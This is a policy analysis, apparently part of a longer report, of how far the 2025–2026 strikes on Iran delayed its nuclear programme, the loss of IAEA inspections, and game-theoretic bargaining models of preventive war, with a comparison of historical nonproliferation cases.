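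Israel's first targets included Natanz, missile sites and individuals. It killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists, among them Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived an assassination attempt in 2010. Over the next few days it damaged several buildings at Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium between chemical forms, and the unfinished reactor at Arak. But Israel had no bomb that could reach the Fordow plant, deep inside a mountain. Prime Minister Netanyahu had said he meant to "eliminate" the programme, and Davenport infers that he was counting on drawing the United States in.

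The United States attacked on the night of 21 June. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* describes seven B-2 bombers dropping fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran warned the United States before retaliating with missiles against an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped on 24 June.

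### The missing uranium and the plant nobody has inspected

The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent just before the war. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA believes about half of the stockpile was in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran had threatened to move its uranium if anyone attacked, and after the first Israeli strikes it told the agency it was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material.

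The United States did not claim to have destroyed the stock. Vice-President JD Vance said the aim was to "bury" it, and the missiles fired at Isfahan may have been meant only to collapse the tunnel entrances. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, told senators that the United States had no conventional weapon able to destroy the deepest parts of the site, according to a CNN report that Davenport cites.

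This matters more than the damage to the plants, at least for a first bomb. On Holdren's figures, uranium at 60 percent needs only the last 3 percent of the enrichment work, or about 160 SWU per bomb. One cascade of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do that in roughly a year, and newer models could do it faster. Iran had been running more than a hundred cascades. It therefore no longer needed most of the capacity that the strikes destroyed to make one bomb, or even several.

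Iran may also have had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. It declared the plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in the same tunnel network as the uranium. If so, and if the plant works, Iran has both the uranium and a place to enrich it under the same mountain. But the plant may equally have been an empty hall when the war began.

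### Months or many years

Within three weeks of the first strikes, officials and analysts had published estimates of the setback that ranged from a few months to "many years". CSIS traced much of the confusion to people answering different questions.

| Source | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | "maybe a few months" | Delay to the programme, apparently meaning a first bomb |
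| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | "matter of months" | Restarting some enrichment |
| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, independent analysts | a year | Building one bomb with what survived |
| Pentagon | one to two years | Delay to the programme, not further defined |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | "years" | Rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "many years" | Delay to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |

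Most of these estimates could be correct at the same time. Iran might get a few cascades running within months, need a year to turn its existing uranium into one bomb, and need many years to rebuild everything it had in May 2025. President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme was most accurate about the buildings.

Israel's estimate conflicts with that of Acton and Lewis, though, because both concern the ability to build a weapon. CSIS thought Israel's view deserved weight because Israeli spies had penetrated Iran so thoroughly, and John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, reportedly shared it. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said Iran "can't do a nuclear weapon without a conversion facility". Iran stored its enriched uranium as a gas, a bomb needs metal, and the strikes had destroyed the plant at Isfahan that made the metal. Losing the plant would delay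 Iran, but US intelligence agencies do not seem to have thought the delay would last many years.

The agencies' view became public in May 2026, two months into the second war. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* cites sources who said that the agencies put Iran's time to a weapon at nine months to a year, as they had since the previous summer. Before June 2025 they had put it at three to six months. By these estimates, the 2025 strikes added three to nine months, or about six months using the midpoints, which is not far from the leaked estimate that Trump had rejected. Misreading "a year from a bomb" as "set back by a year" would roughly double the apparent delay.

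Iran Watch gives a different figure for the period before the strikes. Its summary of Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, a Reuters report on the same assessment, puts the estimate at nine months before the strikes and a year after them. If that were right, the strikes would have gained only about three months. Whoever wrote the summary most likely misread "nine months to a year", the range after the strikes, as a change from nine months to a year. The longer text attributes the three-to-six-month figure to two sources, and CSIS's account of the leaked report also connects nine months with the period after the strikes, so three to six months is the better figure for the period before them.

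Before the strikes, Iran's breakout time was under a week, so nearly all of the three to six months must have been for turning the material into a weapon. After the strikes, Iran would first have had to set up centrifuges somewhere, and then make the weapon without some of its best scientists or its conversion plant.

Nobody can now calculate a breakout time for Iran, because its known plants are in ruins and outsiders do not know where all its uranium is or how many centrifuges it has left. Any attempt to build a bomb would now be a sneak-out using secret plants.

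### The war of 2026

The United States and Iran had resumed talks by February 2026 and held a round on the 26th (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989, and other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire took effect in the second week of April.

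Preventing Iran from building a nuclear weapon was among the stated aims of the war, but most of the bombing hit other targets. American aircraft concentrated on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry. Israel hit some nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, was not surprised that the estimate had stayed the same. As far as he knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. American officials considered sending troops into the tunnels at Isfahan to seize it.

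An unchanged estimate also means that, as far as the agencies could tell, Iran had not moved closer to a bomb in the ten months since the first strikes.

In mid-June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding to end the war. It gave the two governments 60 days, until 17 August, to agree on the nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions. Lincy and Caves (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MoU*, compared the memorandum with the aims announced in February, which included ending the nuclear programme and changing Iran's leaders. They thought it gave Iran an economic windfall and required little in return. Levite objected to the memorandum's vagueness, arguing that in almost 25 years of diplomacy with Iran, precise agreements had worked better than vague ones, even when the precise ones were more permissive.

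Davenport (2026) reported in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that fighting broke out again almost at once. By early August the United States was blockading most of Iran's trade. Nephew (2026) wrote in *What the Next Iran Deal Can Learn from the JPOA* that Iran refused to reopen the strait until the United States returned to the memorandum's terms. Trump held off on a large new attack on 2 August, but the deadline passed without a deal.

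Little had changed by December. Vance, who blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections, had written to the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council to propose direct talks. Trump then told him to work on crime in American cities instead (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). On 1 December Trump said that the United States was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form" (Xinhua, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026). Five days later Iran published an interview in which its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said diplomacy was still possible. He wanted the United States either to meet seven Iranian demands or to take steps to build trust first (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

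### Eighteen months without inspection

When the bombing began in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors from the field for their safety. Iran's parliament then passed a law prohibiting cooperation with the agency until Iran had security guarantees for its plants and scientists. In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections at the bombed sites, but Iran never carried it out. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran formally ended the agreement that November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution critical of Iran.

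Inspectors returned to the plants that had not been bombed, and by February 2026 they had visited nearly all of them at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The June memorandum raised hopes of further inspections, and Grossi said that inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)). Those inspections did not take place, and in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, the agency inspected only the Bushehr power reactor, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

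The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, so by then it had missed about seventeen in a row. In September the United States, Britain, France and Germany noted that the IAEA could no longer verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). The familiar figure of 440.9 kg is an estimate of how much highly enriched uranium Iran had in June 2025. It does not show where the uranium is now or whether Iran has enriched any of it further.

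Iran says it will let inspectors return once the threats against it end. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes Iran's complaint about "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president. In *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, Stephen N R reports that Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, also suggested that a visit might be used to measure how well American weapons had worked. These arguments are convenient for a government with something to hide, but they are not absurd, because an accurate inspection report would show Israel and the United States which targets they had missed, and both have shown that they will attack again. The threat of another strike therefore gives Iran a reason to keep inspectors out, even though their findings might make a strike unnecessary.

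### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran does not seem to be rushing to rebuild the bombed plants. Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reported little movement at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan in July 2026, but continuing work at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex beside Natanz that inspectors have never been allowed to visit. The complex is partly a product of sabotage, since Iran began digging there after the explosion of July 2020. Bermudez's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time.

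Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) reports that analysts believe the complex could withstand the largest American bunker-busting bombs, and that the United States is working on ways to attack it. Nobody outside Iran knows what it will contain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges there after the 2025 war (Edelson 2026, *Israel believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges to deeply buried mountain tunnels*). If that is true, far more than a few cascades of centrifuges survived, and estimates based on the damage at Natanz and Fordow are too optimistic. But the report is unconfirmed, and it came while Israel was arguing for further action against Iran.

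The evidence about the uranium at Isfahan is mixed. In June 2026, American intelligence sources told CNN that Iran was collapsing tunnels and laying mines at the entrances to its stockpile (Crissy, 2026, *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans*). That would make sense as a defence against a commando raid, but it would also make the uranium harder for Iran to use quickly. In November, however, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance and asked for urgent access. The Arms Control Association presumes that the agency is worried about Iran moving uranium towards the uninspected enrichment plant.

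Not every new tunnel in Iran is for nuclear work. In November the Institute for Science and International Security identified a large buried site at Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Sam Lair, an analyst quoted in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026), thought it resembled a missile base but said it was too early to tell. Inspectors could settle such questions in a day, but without them any sufficiently deep site could be an enrichment plant.

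### The Iranian debate on a bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Members of Iran's parliament drafted a bill to withdraw during the war of June 2025, but chose the law against cooperating with the IAEA instead. In September 2026 another withdrawal bill went to the parliament's presiding board. Its sponsor argued that, after two attacks, membership only harmed Iran.

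A member of the national security committee, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that Iran would not leave the treaty, on instructions from higher officials. He thought it should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even discussing withdrawal would harm Iran, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto's *Iranian parliamentary proposal to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). His reasoning helps explain why a government that wanted a bomb might stay in the treaty. Saddam Hussein kept Iraq in it for much the same reason after Israel bombed Osirak.

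The argument intensified in November. One senior member of parliament called withdrawal from the NPT a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)). Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90 percent for propulsion and insisted that this need not mean a bomb. On 23 November, Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of the national security committee, said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law when the country's leaders decided on it, according to *Fars* (2026) in Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

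So the decision lies with the leadership, which had not taken that step by early December. Some of this talk is probably bargaining, since the threat to leave is one of the few Iran can make without using force. But announcing withdrawal would give Israel and the United States a public reason to attack during the three-month notice period.

### Did the strikes buy time?

Defenders of the strikes can point to real gains. In June 2025 Iran already had enough near-weapons-grade uranium for ten bombs, and it was producing more at plants that could bring such uranium to weapons grade within days. Those plants have stopped, and Iranian officials said in 2025 that the country was no longer enriching. Israel has shown that it can find and kill the people who would build a weapon, which may deter others from joining them. David Albright argues that bombs can destroy "know-how", though not knowledge,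 and that the loss of experienced scientists makes an Iranian bomb less certain to work. Rubio adds that Iran would find it harder to protect a rush to build a weapon because it has lost much of its air defence.

The alternative to striking in 2025 was also much worse than the 2015 deal. Inspectors had already lost their extra powers, and Iran's breakout time was too short for anyone to respond before it had enough material for a bomb. The programme was less closely watched than it had been in 2016, which weakens the criticism that the strikes ended a well-watched programme.

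Even so, inspectors still saw the uranium regularly and would have noticed within weeks if it had disappeared, leaving most of the three to six months that Iran needed for a weapon. The strikes added about six months to that time, but they also removed the inspectors. Other governments therefore gained warning time only if their spies would discover a secret effort within about six months of its start. Israel's spies might well have done so in 2025, given how much they knew. Such a discovery becomes less likely as time passes, because outsiders' knowledge of Iran's uranium, centrifuges and staff is increasingly out of date, and Iran is still digging.

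It is plausible, but harder to prove, that the strikes strengthened Iran's motive for a bomb. Iran has been attacked twice during negotiations, whereas nobody has tried to bomb North Korea since it tested its first nuclear device. US intelligence judged that Khamenei had kept the weapons programme halted since 2003, and he is now dead. His successors have seen that being close to a bomb did not protect him. They could conclude that they need an actual bomb, or that any attempt to get one would be discovered and lead to another war.

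Iran's actions since then do not show which conclusion its leaders have drawn. Refusing inspections and building deeper tunnels would suit a secret weapons programme, but would also suit a government that expects more bombing and wants to keep its options open. The lack of evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb is only mildly reassuring when inspectors cannot look, as Iraq's undetected programme after the Osirak raid showed. But the attackers have strong reason to publish any proof of an Iranian weapons effort, and they have not published any.

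If Iran had not decided to build a bomb by June 2025, the strikes have so far delayed nothing. They may still have been worthwhile as insurance against a later decision, but that depends on how the United States and Israel use the months they gained. They spent the first eight preparing for and negotiating towards a settlement, then went to war again before the talks had finished. Hussain, in *2 wars later US Iran nuclear diplomacy returns square one*, observed in June 2026 that diplomacy was roughly back where it had been before the fighting, and it has since stalled. Trump said in November that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer", and Netanyahu is pressing him for more military action. A third campaign would have to deal with uranium whose location nobody outside Iran can confirm, and with a site under a mountain that American bombs may not be able to reach.

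## Bargaining models of preventive war and nonproliferation deals

The wars of 2025 and 2026 both began while American and Iranian diplomats were negotiating. All the governments involved suffered substantial losses, which they could have avoided through a settlement that gave each roughly what it could expect from a war. Political scientists have built models of why governments fail to reach such settlements. These models also help show when delaying a rival's weapon makes war less likely and when it only postpones the war.

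### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses an example to show why war between rational states is puzzling. Two states have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Because war always costs something, such splits exist in almost any dispute. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what stops them from agreeing on one.

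Fearon finds two convincing answers. One is private information. A government knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rivals do, and it has reason to exaggerate them. The other is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. Fearon also considers prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over these are commitment problems too. Two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as in a war, if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

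Preventive war comes from the commitment problem. People often suppose that a declining state attacks because it expects its rival to attack later. In Fearon's account it attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. A state with a new bomb might get its way in one dispute after another without ever using it. It would gladly promise restraint now if the promise saved it from attack, but both sides know that it would have no reason to keep the promise later. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was not worth proposing. (*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligent AI.)

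### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. One, the rising state, has a weapons programme that will succeed next period, and the other is the declining state. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize in every period from then on.

The declining state would win a war now with probability $p$. After the programme succeeds, that probability falls by $D$ and stays there. Both states value next period's prize at a fraction $d$ of this period's, so a prize of 1 in every period is worth $1/(1-d)$ today. War costs the declining state $c_1$ and the rising state $c_2$. Fighting now is therefore worth this much to the declining state:

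$$\frac{p}{1-d} - c_1$$

If it waits, the most the rising state can offer it this period is the whole prize, worth 1. From next period on, the rising state would win a war with probability $1-p+D$, so it will accept no less than $(1-p+D)/(1-d) - c_2$. The declining state can get at most what remains, which is $(p-D)/(1-d) + c_2$. Waiting is worth at most:

$$1 + d\left(\frac{p-D}{1-d} + c_2\right)$$

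War now beats even the best available peace when the first expression is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

$$\frac{dD}{1-d} > (1-p) + c_1 + d\,c_2$$

The left side is what the declining state will lose over all later periods because of the shift in power. The right side is the sum of its gains from peace. It can get the whole prize this period instead of a chance at it, it avoids its own war cost, and it may be able to claim what its rival saves by not fighting.

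If $p = 0.6$, $D = 0.3$, $d = 0.9$ and war costs are 1 for each state, the left side is 2.7 and the right side is 2.3, so the declining state attacks. War is worth 5 to it, while waiting is worth at most 4.6.

In Powell's more general version of this condition, bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows in a single period by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. In the example, the rising state could secure 3 by fighting now or 6 by fighting next period. The 6 is worth 5.4 today, so the state's power grows by 2.4, which is more than the 2 in combined war costs that peace would save.

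Now suppose the programme has only an 80 percent chance of success and a failure would be final. The expected loss from the shift falls to 2.16, which is less than 2.3, so a deal exists that the declining state prefers to war. Such a deal exists as long as the chance of success is below about 85 percent.

This result may overstate the prospects for peace because it assumes that the declining state gets everything the two sides save by not fighting later. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes all the offers, and once it is stronger it concedes only enough to make its rival indifferent between accepting and fighting. The right side of the inequality then drops from 2.3 to 0.5, and the declining state attacks unless the programme's chance of success is below about 19 percent. When the chance of success lies between the two thresholds, peace depends on the two sides' relative bargaining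 power.

The example's result also depends on failure being final. In *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012), a state that fails to get a weapon in one period can try again in the next. With the example's numbers, the declining state then waits only if its rival's chance of success in each period is below about 56 percent. At 80 percent it attacks after all, because even if the rival failed, the declining state would face the same danger a period later.

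### What a delay changes

If sabotage delays the shift in power from next period to five periods from now and changes nothing else, the declining state no longer has a reason to attack today. War is worth 5 to the declining state if it starts now and 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, if it starts next period, so waiting is better as long as the declining state gets more than half the prize in the meantime, which the rising state can easily give it. But in the last period before the shift, the original numbers return, and the declining state attacks because its incentive to do so is as strong as it was before the sabotage.

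Such a delay can still prevent a war, because the rising state's government may fall or lose interest in the programme before the five periods are up, and the declining state would then not be tempted to attack. If the programme survives the delay, though, the declining state has as much reason to attack as it had at the start.

A measure that makes the programme less likely ever to succeed does weaken the temptation, as the move from 100 to 80 percent showed. Losing its reactor seems to have ended Syria's programme, but losing centrifuges never ended Iran's.

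A long breakout time works differently, by removing the reason to attack early. The argument for waiting assumed that the declining state could fight next period on the same terms, which is true only if it would notice a dash for the bomb and could respond before the dash succeeded. If breakout takes longer than detection, decision and response together, an attack next year will work as well as an attack today. If breakout takes only a week, any week might be the last chance to attack. On this reasoning, the main benefit of the 2015 nuclear deal was that the United States could safely hold off on attacking Iran, whether or not Iran was planning a bomb. As the deal's limits expired, the incentive to attack would have returned on a schedule known in advance.

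### Hidden programmes and attacks on suspicion

So far the rising state has grown stronger without doing anything, as when its economy outgrows its neighbours'. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the government from making it, and there is peace. In the worked example, a visible programme leads to a war worth 3 to the rising state, which could have secured at least that much without a programme.

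An undetected programme is far more attractive to the rising state, which can then secure 6 from the next period on. Imperfect detection therefore tempts governments to build in secret and reveal the weapon only once it is finished. Their rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

The example gives a rough idea of how sure a state would have to be before attacking. Doubt about whether a programme exists lowers the expected cost of the shift in the same way as doubt about whether the programme will succeed. A state that is 90 percent sure puts that expected cost at 2.43, which is more than 2.3, so it attacks. One time in ten, the country it attacks will have had no programme. The state would have to be more certain if the costs of war were higher, and less certain if the weapon were more dangerous.

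In this model, inspections thus discourage a government from starting a secret programme and protect a government that has not started one. Without them, Iran now has a better chance of building a bomb unnoticed, but is also less likely to be able to prove that it is not building one.

### Why an attacker waits, and why a builder hides its progress

President Truman wrote himself a note in June 1946 about stocking up on atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. The United States knew that the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb but did nothing to stop it, and the first Soviet test came in 1949. Some accounts stress that the United States was unready for another war or had moral objections to starting one. Bas and Coe add that it expected the Soviet programme to take much longer.

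In one bargaining model of preventive war, a nuclear programme becomes more likely to succeed in any given period as the work advances. Attacking early would mean fighting a war years before it was necessary, so a state considering an attack watches and waits until success looks close. By waiting, it accepts some risk that the programme will finish sooner than expected. A government that lets a rival get the bomb may therefore have been willing to fight but waited too long.

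The model also explains why a state would conceal the progress of a known nuclear programme. If outsiders could follow every step, they would wait for the last one and then attack. When they can't see any progress, the chance that the programme will succeed in any one year may never look high enough to justify a war. Israel bombed both Osirak and Al Kibar shortly before they could start up, which fits the prediction that attackers wait. The timing is not clear evidence for the model, because Israel also wanted to strike before the reactors became radioactive.

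In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the builder decides whether to invest, and the other state sees its progress only imperfectly. Luck determines when the programme advances and when the other state finds out. The results include bombs that take the other state by surprise, crises over suspected progress and possibly wars fought by mistake.

According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the 2016 paper, sabotage, better intelligence and better means of attack can discourage some governments from seeking a bomb while encouraging others. Sabotage might encourage a government by making a programme safer to start. If everyone expects sabotage to slow the programme, nobody has an urgent reason to bomb it, and a government that feared an early attack might go ahead.

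### Buying off a programme

A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A nonproliferation deal is similar, except that the rising state usually wants something in return.

In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, Spaniel (2019) asks why such a deal would hold. He distinguishes three situations. If the threat of preventive war is credible, the rising state does not build a bomb and gets nothing for its restraint. If a bomb costs too much, the rising state also does not build one. Otherwise, the other state immediately offers concessions in proportion to the programme's value, and the rising state accepts them. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) gives such deals as one reason there are only nine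 nuclear states, when President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there might be 25 by the 1970s.

If the declining state's war cost in the worked example rises from 1 to 2, war is worth only 4 to it and its threat to attack is not credible. The rising state can secure 0.3 of the prize in each period without a bomb and 0.6 with one. If building the bomb takes one period and costs 1, the programme is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 6 − 1, or 4.7, to the rising state, the same as 0.47 of the prize in every period. If the declining state concedes that much, it keeps 0.53 in every period, worth 5.3 in total. If it refuses and its rival builds the bomb, it gets 4.3.

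Neither state needs to trust the other, because the rival will build a bomb if the declining state stops paying, and will lose the payments if it builds one. Something like this happened after 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions and Iran expanded its enrichment, although Iran did not build a bomb.

A delay reduces the concession needed for such a deal. If the bomb would take five periods to build instead of one, the programme is worth only about 3.8, and the rising state will settle for 0.38 of the prize. The concession it can demand above its original 0.3 falls by more than half, even though the programme is just as certain to produce a weapon. Export controls and sabotage could be useful for this reason alone, provided that someone then offers a deal.

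Spaniel concludes in Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation* that explaining proliferation requires explaining why bargaining failed. His book devotes a chapter to one possible reason, that the credibility of preventive war can change over time. A government whose enemies are exhausted now but will recover may prefer to build nuclear weapons before they do.

In Bas and Coe's (2018) theory, a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one. Deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous but is backed by the threat of immediate conflict, whereas an early deal is backed only by sanctions. A government that expects a generous late offer has reason to refuse an early one and continue its programme.

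This fits poorly with Spaniel's theory, in which deals happen where the threat of war is weak. The results probably differ because a deal saves the cost of building the bomb in Spaniel's model, but avoids the losses from conflict in Bas and Coe's. For a country under heavy sanctions and the threat of air strikes, those losses are probably larger than the cost of the bomb.

South Korea's early settlement for few concessions fits this idea fairly well, as do the later, more generous deals with North Korea and Iran. But three cases are too few to test the theory, and greater American leverage over South Korea could by itself explain why it settled for less.

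If Bas and Coe are right, setting back an advanced programme can also make a settlement harder to reach, because it may move the programme from the late stage, when both sides urgently want a deal, back to the middle stage, when neither does. The stalled talks since the bombing of Iran are consistent with this, though two wars have given both governments plenty of other reasons not to agree.

### Three weaknesses of the models

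In most of these models, the winner of a war takes the prize for good and the loser never rebuilds. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless it destroys one of the states. A surviving state can start growing again, and its promises will be no more credible than before.

The strikes described in this report were far more limited than a final war. Suppose the declining state in the worked example can launch a strike that only delays the shift in power by five periods. The delay is worth about 1.1 to it, compared with 2.7 for preventing the shift altogether, and would barely cover a war cost of 1. Governments consider limited strikes because they should cost less than a full war, but as Bas and Coe note, the attacker might have to repeat them.

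Powell thinks many models wrongly leave out the cost of holding off a rival year after year. A state may come to prefer a war that promises to end that expense. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring a nuclear-armed Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. Sanctions, patrols and repeated air strikes are also recurring expenses, so a policy of permanent delay has to be cheap enough for the state to sustain.

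The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Fearon says he leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the harm, although he thinks they are very important in practice. Powell shows how much difference such leaders can make. Suppose that a country has an 80 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize, and that whoever holds power keeps nine-tenths of what the country gets. A government with an even chance of surviving in peacetime, but an 80 percent chance after a victory, does better by fighting, even though the country as a whole would do better with a deal. Menachem Begin ordered the Osirak raid three weeks before an election. The timing does not prove that he did it for votes, but a model that treats Israel as a single decision-maker leaves out that possible motive.

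For a study of delay, the most serious omission is the provocation effect, in which an attack or an act of sabotage can make the rising state want the weapon more or work harder for it. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the states' motives never change, so an attack or sabotage can only set the rising state back. Fearon makes this assumption deliberately, to show that war can occur even between states that understand each other perfectly, and he does not deny that changing motives matter.

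Sabotage that cut the chance of success in each period from 60 to 50 percent would put it below the example's 56 percent threshold, so the declining state would wait. If the rising state then hired more scientists and raised the chance back to 60 percent, the sabotage would have achieved nothing. If it also moved the work underground, outsiders would know less about its progress. Iraq did both after the Osirak raid, but how much the raid caused this is still disputed, so there is no reliable estimate of how strongly such attacks provoke the target to put into the model.

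## What the nuclear cases have in common and how much a delay is worth

To apply the bargaining models to a real rival, a government would need to know how often delayed states give up and how often a measure meant to slow them makes them try harder. The table compares nine attempts at delay in seven countries.

| Case | Means | Stage of the programme | Reliance on foreign supply | Inspection | Delay gained | Use of the time | Outcome |
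|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1956–68 | Government put off its decision | Design work, no reprocessing plant | Growing | Followed the treaty | 12 years | Opinion turned against a bomb | Gave up |
| South Korea, 1976–82 | Pressure, blocked purchase | No source of plutonium | High | Yes | 5–6 years | US reaffirmed the alliance; Park died | Gave up |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Pressure | Reactor running, no separation plant | High | Yes, with American visits | 11–12 years | An informant and a new president | Gave up after a second attempt |
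| Iraq, 1981 | Air strike | Reactor not yet started | High | Declared sites only | Disputed, from almost none to 15 years | Outsiders missed the new programme | Secret programme until the 1991 war |
| North Korea, 1994–2002 | Agreement | Fuel rods with plutonium for 5–6 bombs | Low | At Yongbyon, until 2002 | 8 years without new plutonium | Little until 1998, then unfinished talks | Tested a bomb in 2006 |
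| Syria, 2007 | Air strike | Reactor almost complete | High | One visit, then refusal | No bomb since | Attacker kept silent; civil war from 2011 | No known successor |
| Iran, 2009–21 | Sabotage and killings | Enrichment plant running | Low | Yes, reduced in 2021 | Little in output, perhaps more in expansion | Sanctions and talks | Enrichment to 60 percent |
| Iran, 2015–18 | Agreement | 2–3 months from material for a bomb | Low | Yes, with wider access | Breakout time rose to a year | US left in the third year | Breakout time of a week by 2022 |
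| Iran, 2025–26 | Air strikes | Ten bombs' worth of 60 percent uranium | Low | Lost at the enrichment sites | About 6 months on the time to a weapon | Talks, then a second war | Undecided |

The entries under "delay gained" measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. For example, the 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, while the raid on Osirak may have postponed a bomb that Iraq was not yet seriously trying to build.

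### Abandonment, postponement and acceleration

Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Syria all stopped. None of them had a complete route to bomb material when the delay began, and each relied on foreigners for something it could not easily replace, such as reactor fuel or a whole reactor. South Korea and Taiwan also relied on the United States for their defence.

North Korea and Iran could make bomb material at home, in plants they knew how to repair. Agreements and sabotage slowed or temporarily stopped production, but it picked up again once the agreements failed or engineers replaced the broken machines.

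Iraq is an exception to this pattern. It lost a foreign-supplied reactor, as Syria did, but had the money and the scientists to switch to enrichment. Losing a supplier probably ends a programme only if the state lacks the means to pursue another route.

Nuclear programs sped up most clearly in Iraq after 1981 and in Iran in 2020 and 2021. Both cases followed publicly known attacks on states that had the people and equipment to respond. Inspectors also saw less of both countries' nuclear work after the attacks, whereas pressure and agreements mostly gave inspectors more access for a time.

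Seven cases are too few to prove much of this. If every country except North Korea and Iran counts as dependent on foreign supply, the four that gave up are all among the five dependent ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because picking four of the seven countries at random would give the same result one time in seven. The dependent countries were also at an earlier stage than North Korea and Iran, so we cannot use these cases to separate the effect of dependence from the effect of acting early.

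Governments also chose their methods according to the target, so pressure may look better than bombing partly because they used it on easier cases. The United States put pressure on allies because they were allies, while Israel bombed enemies that it had no means of pressuring.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941

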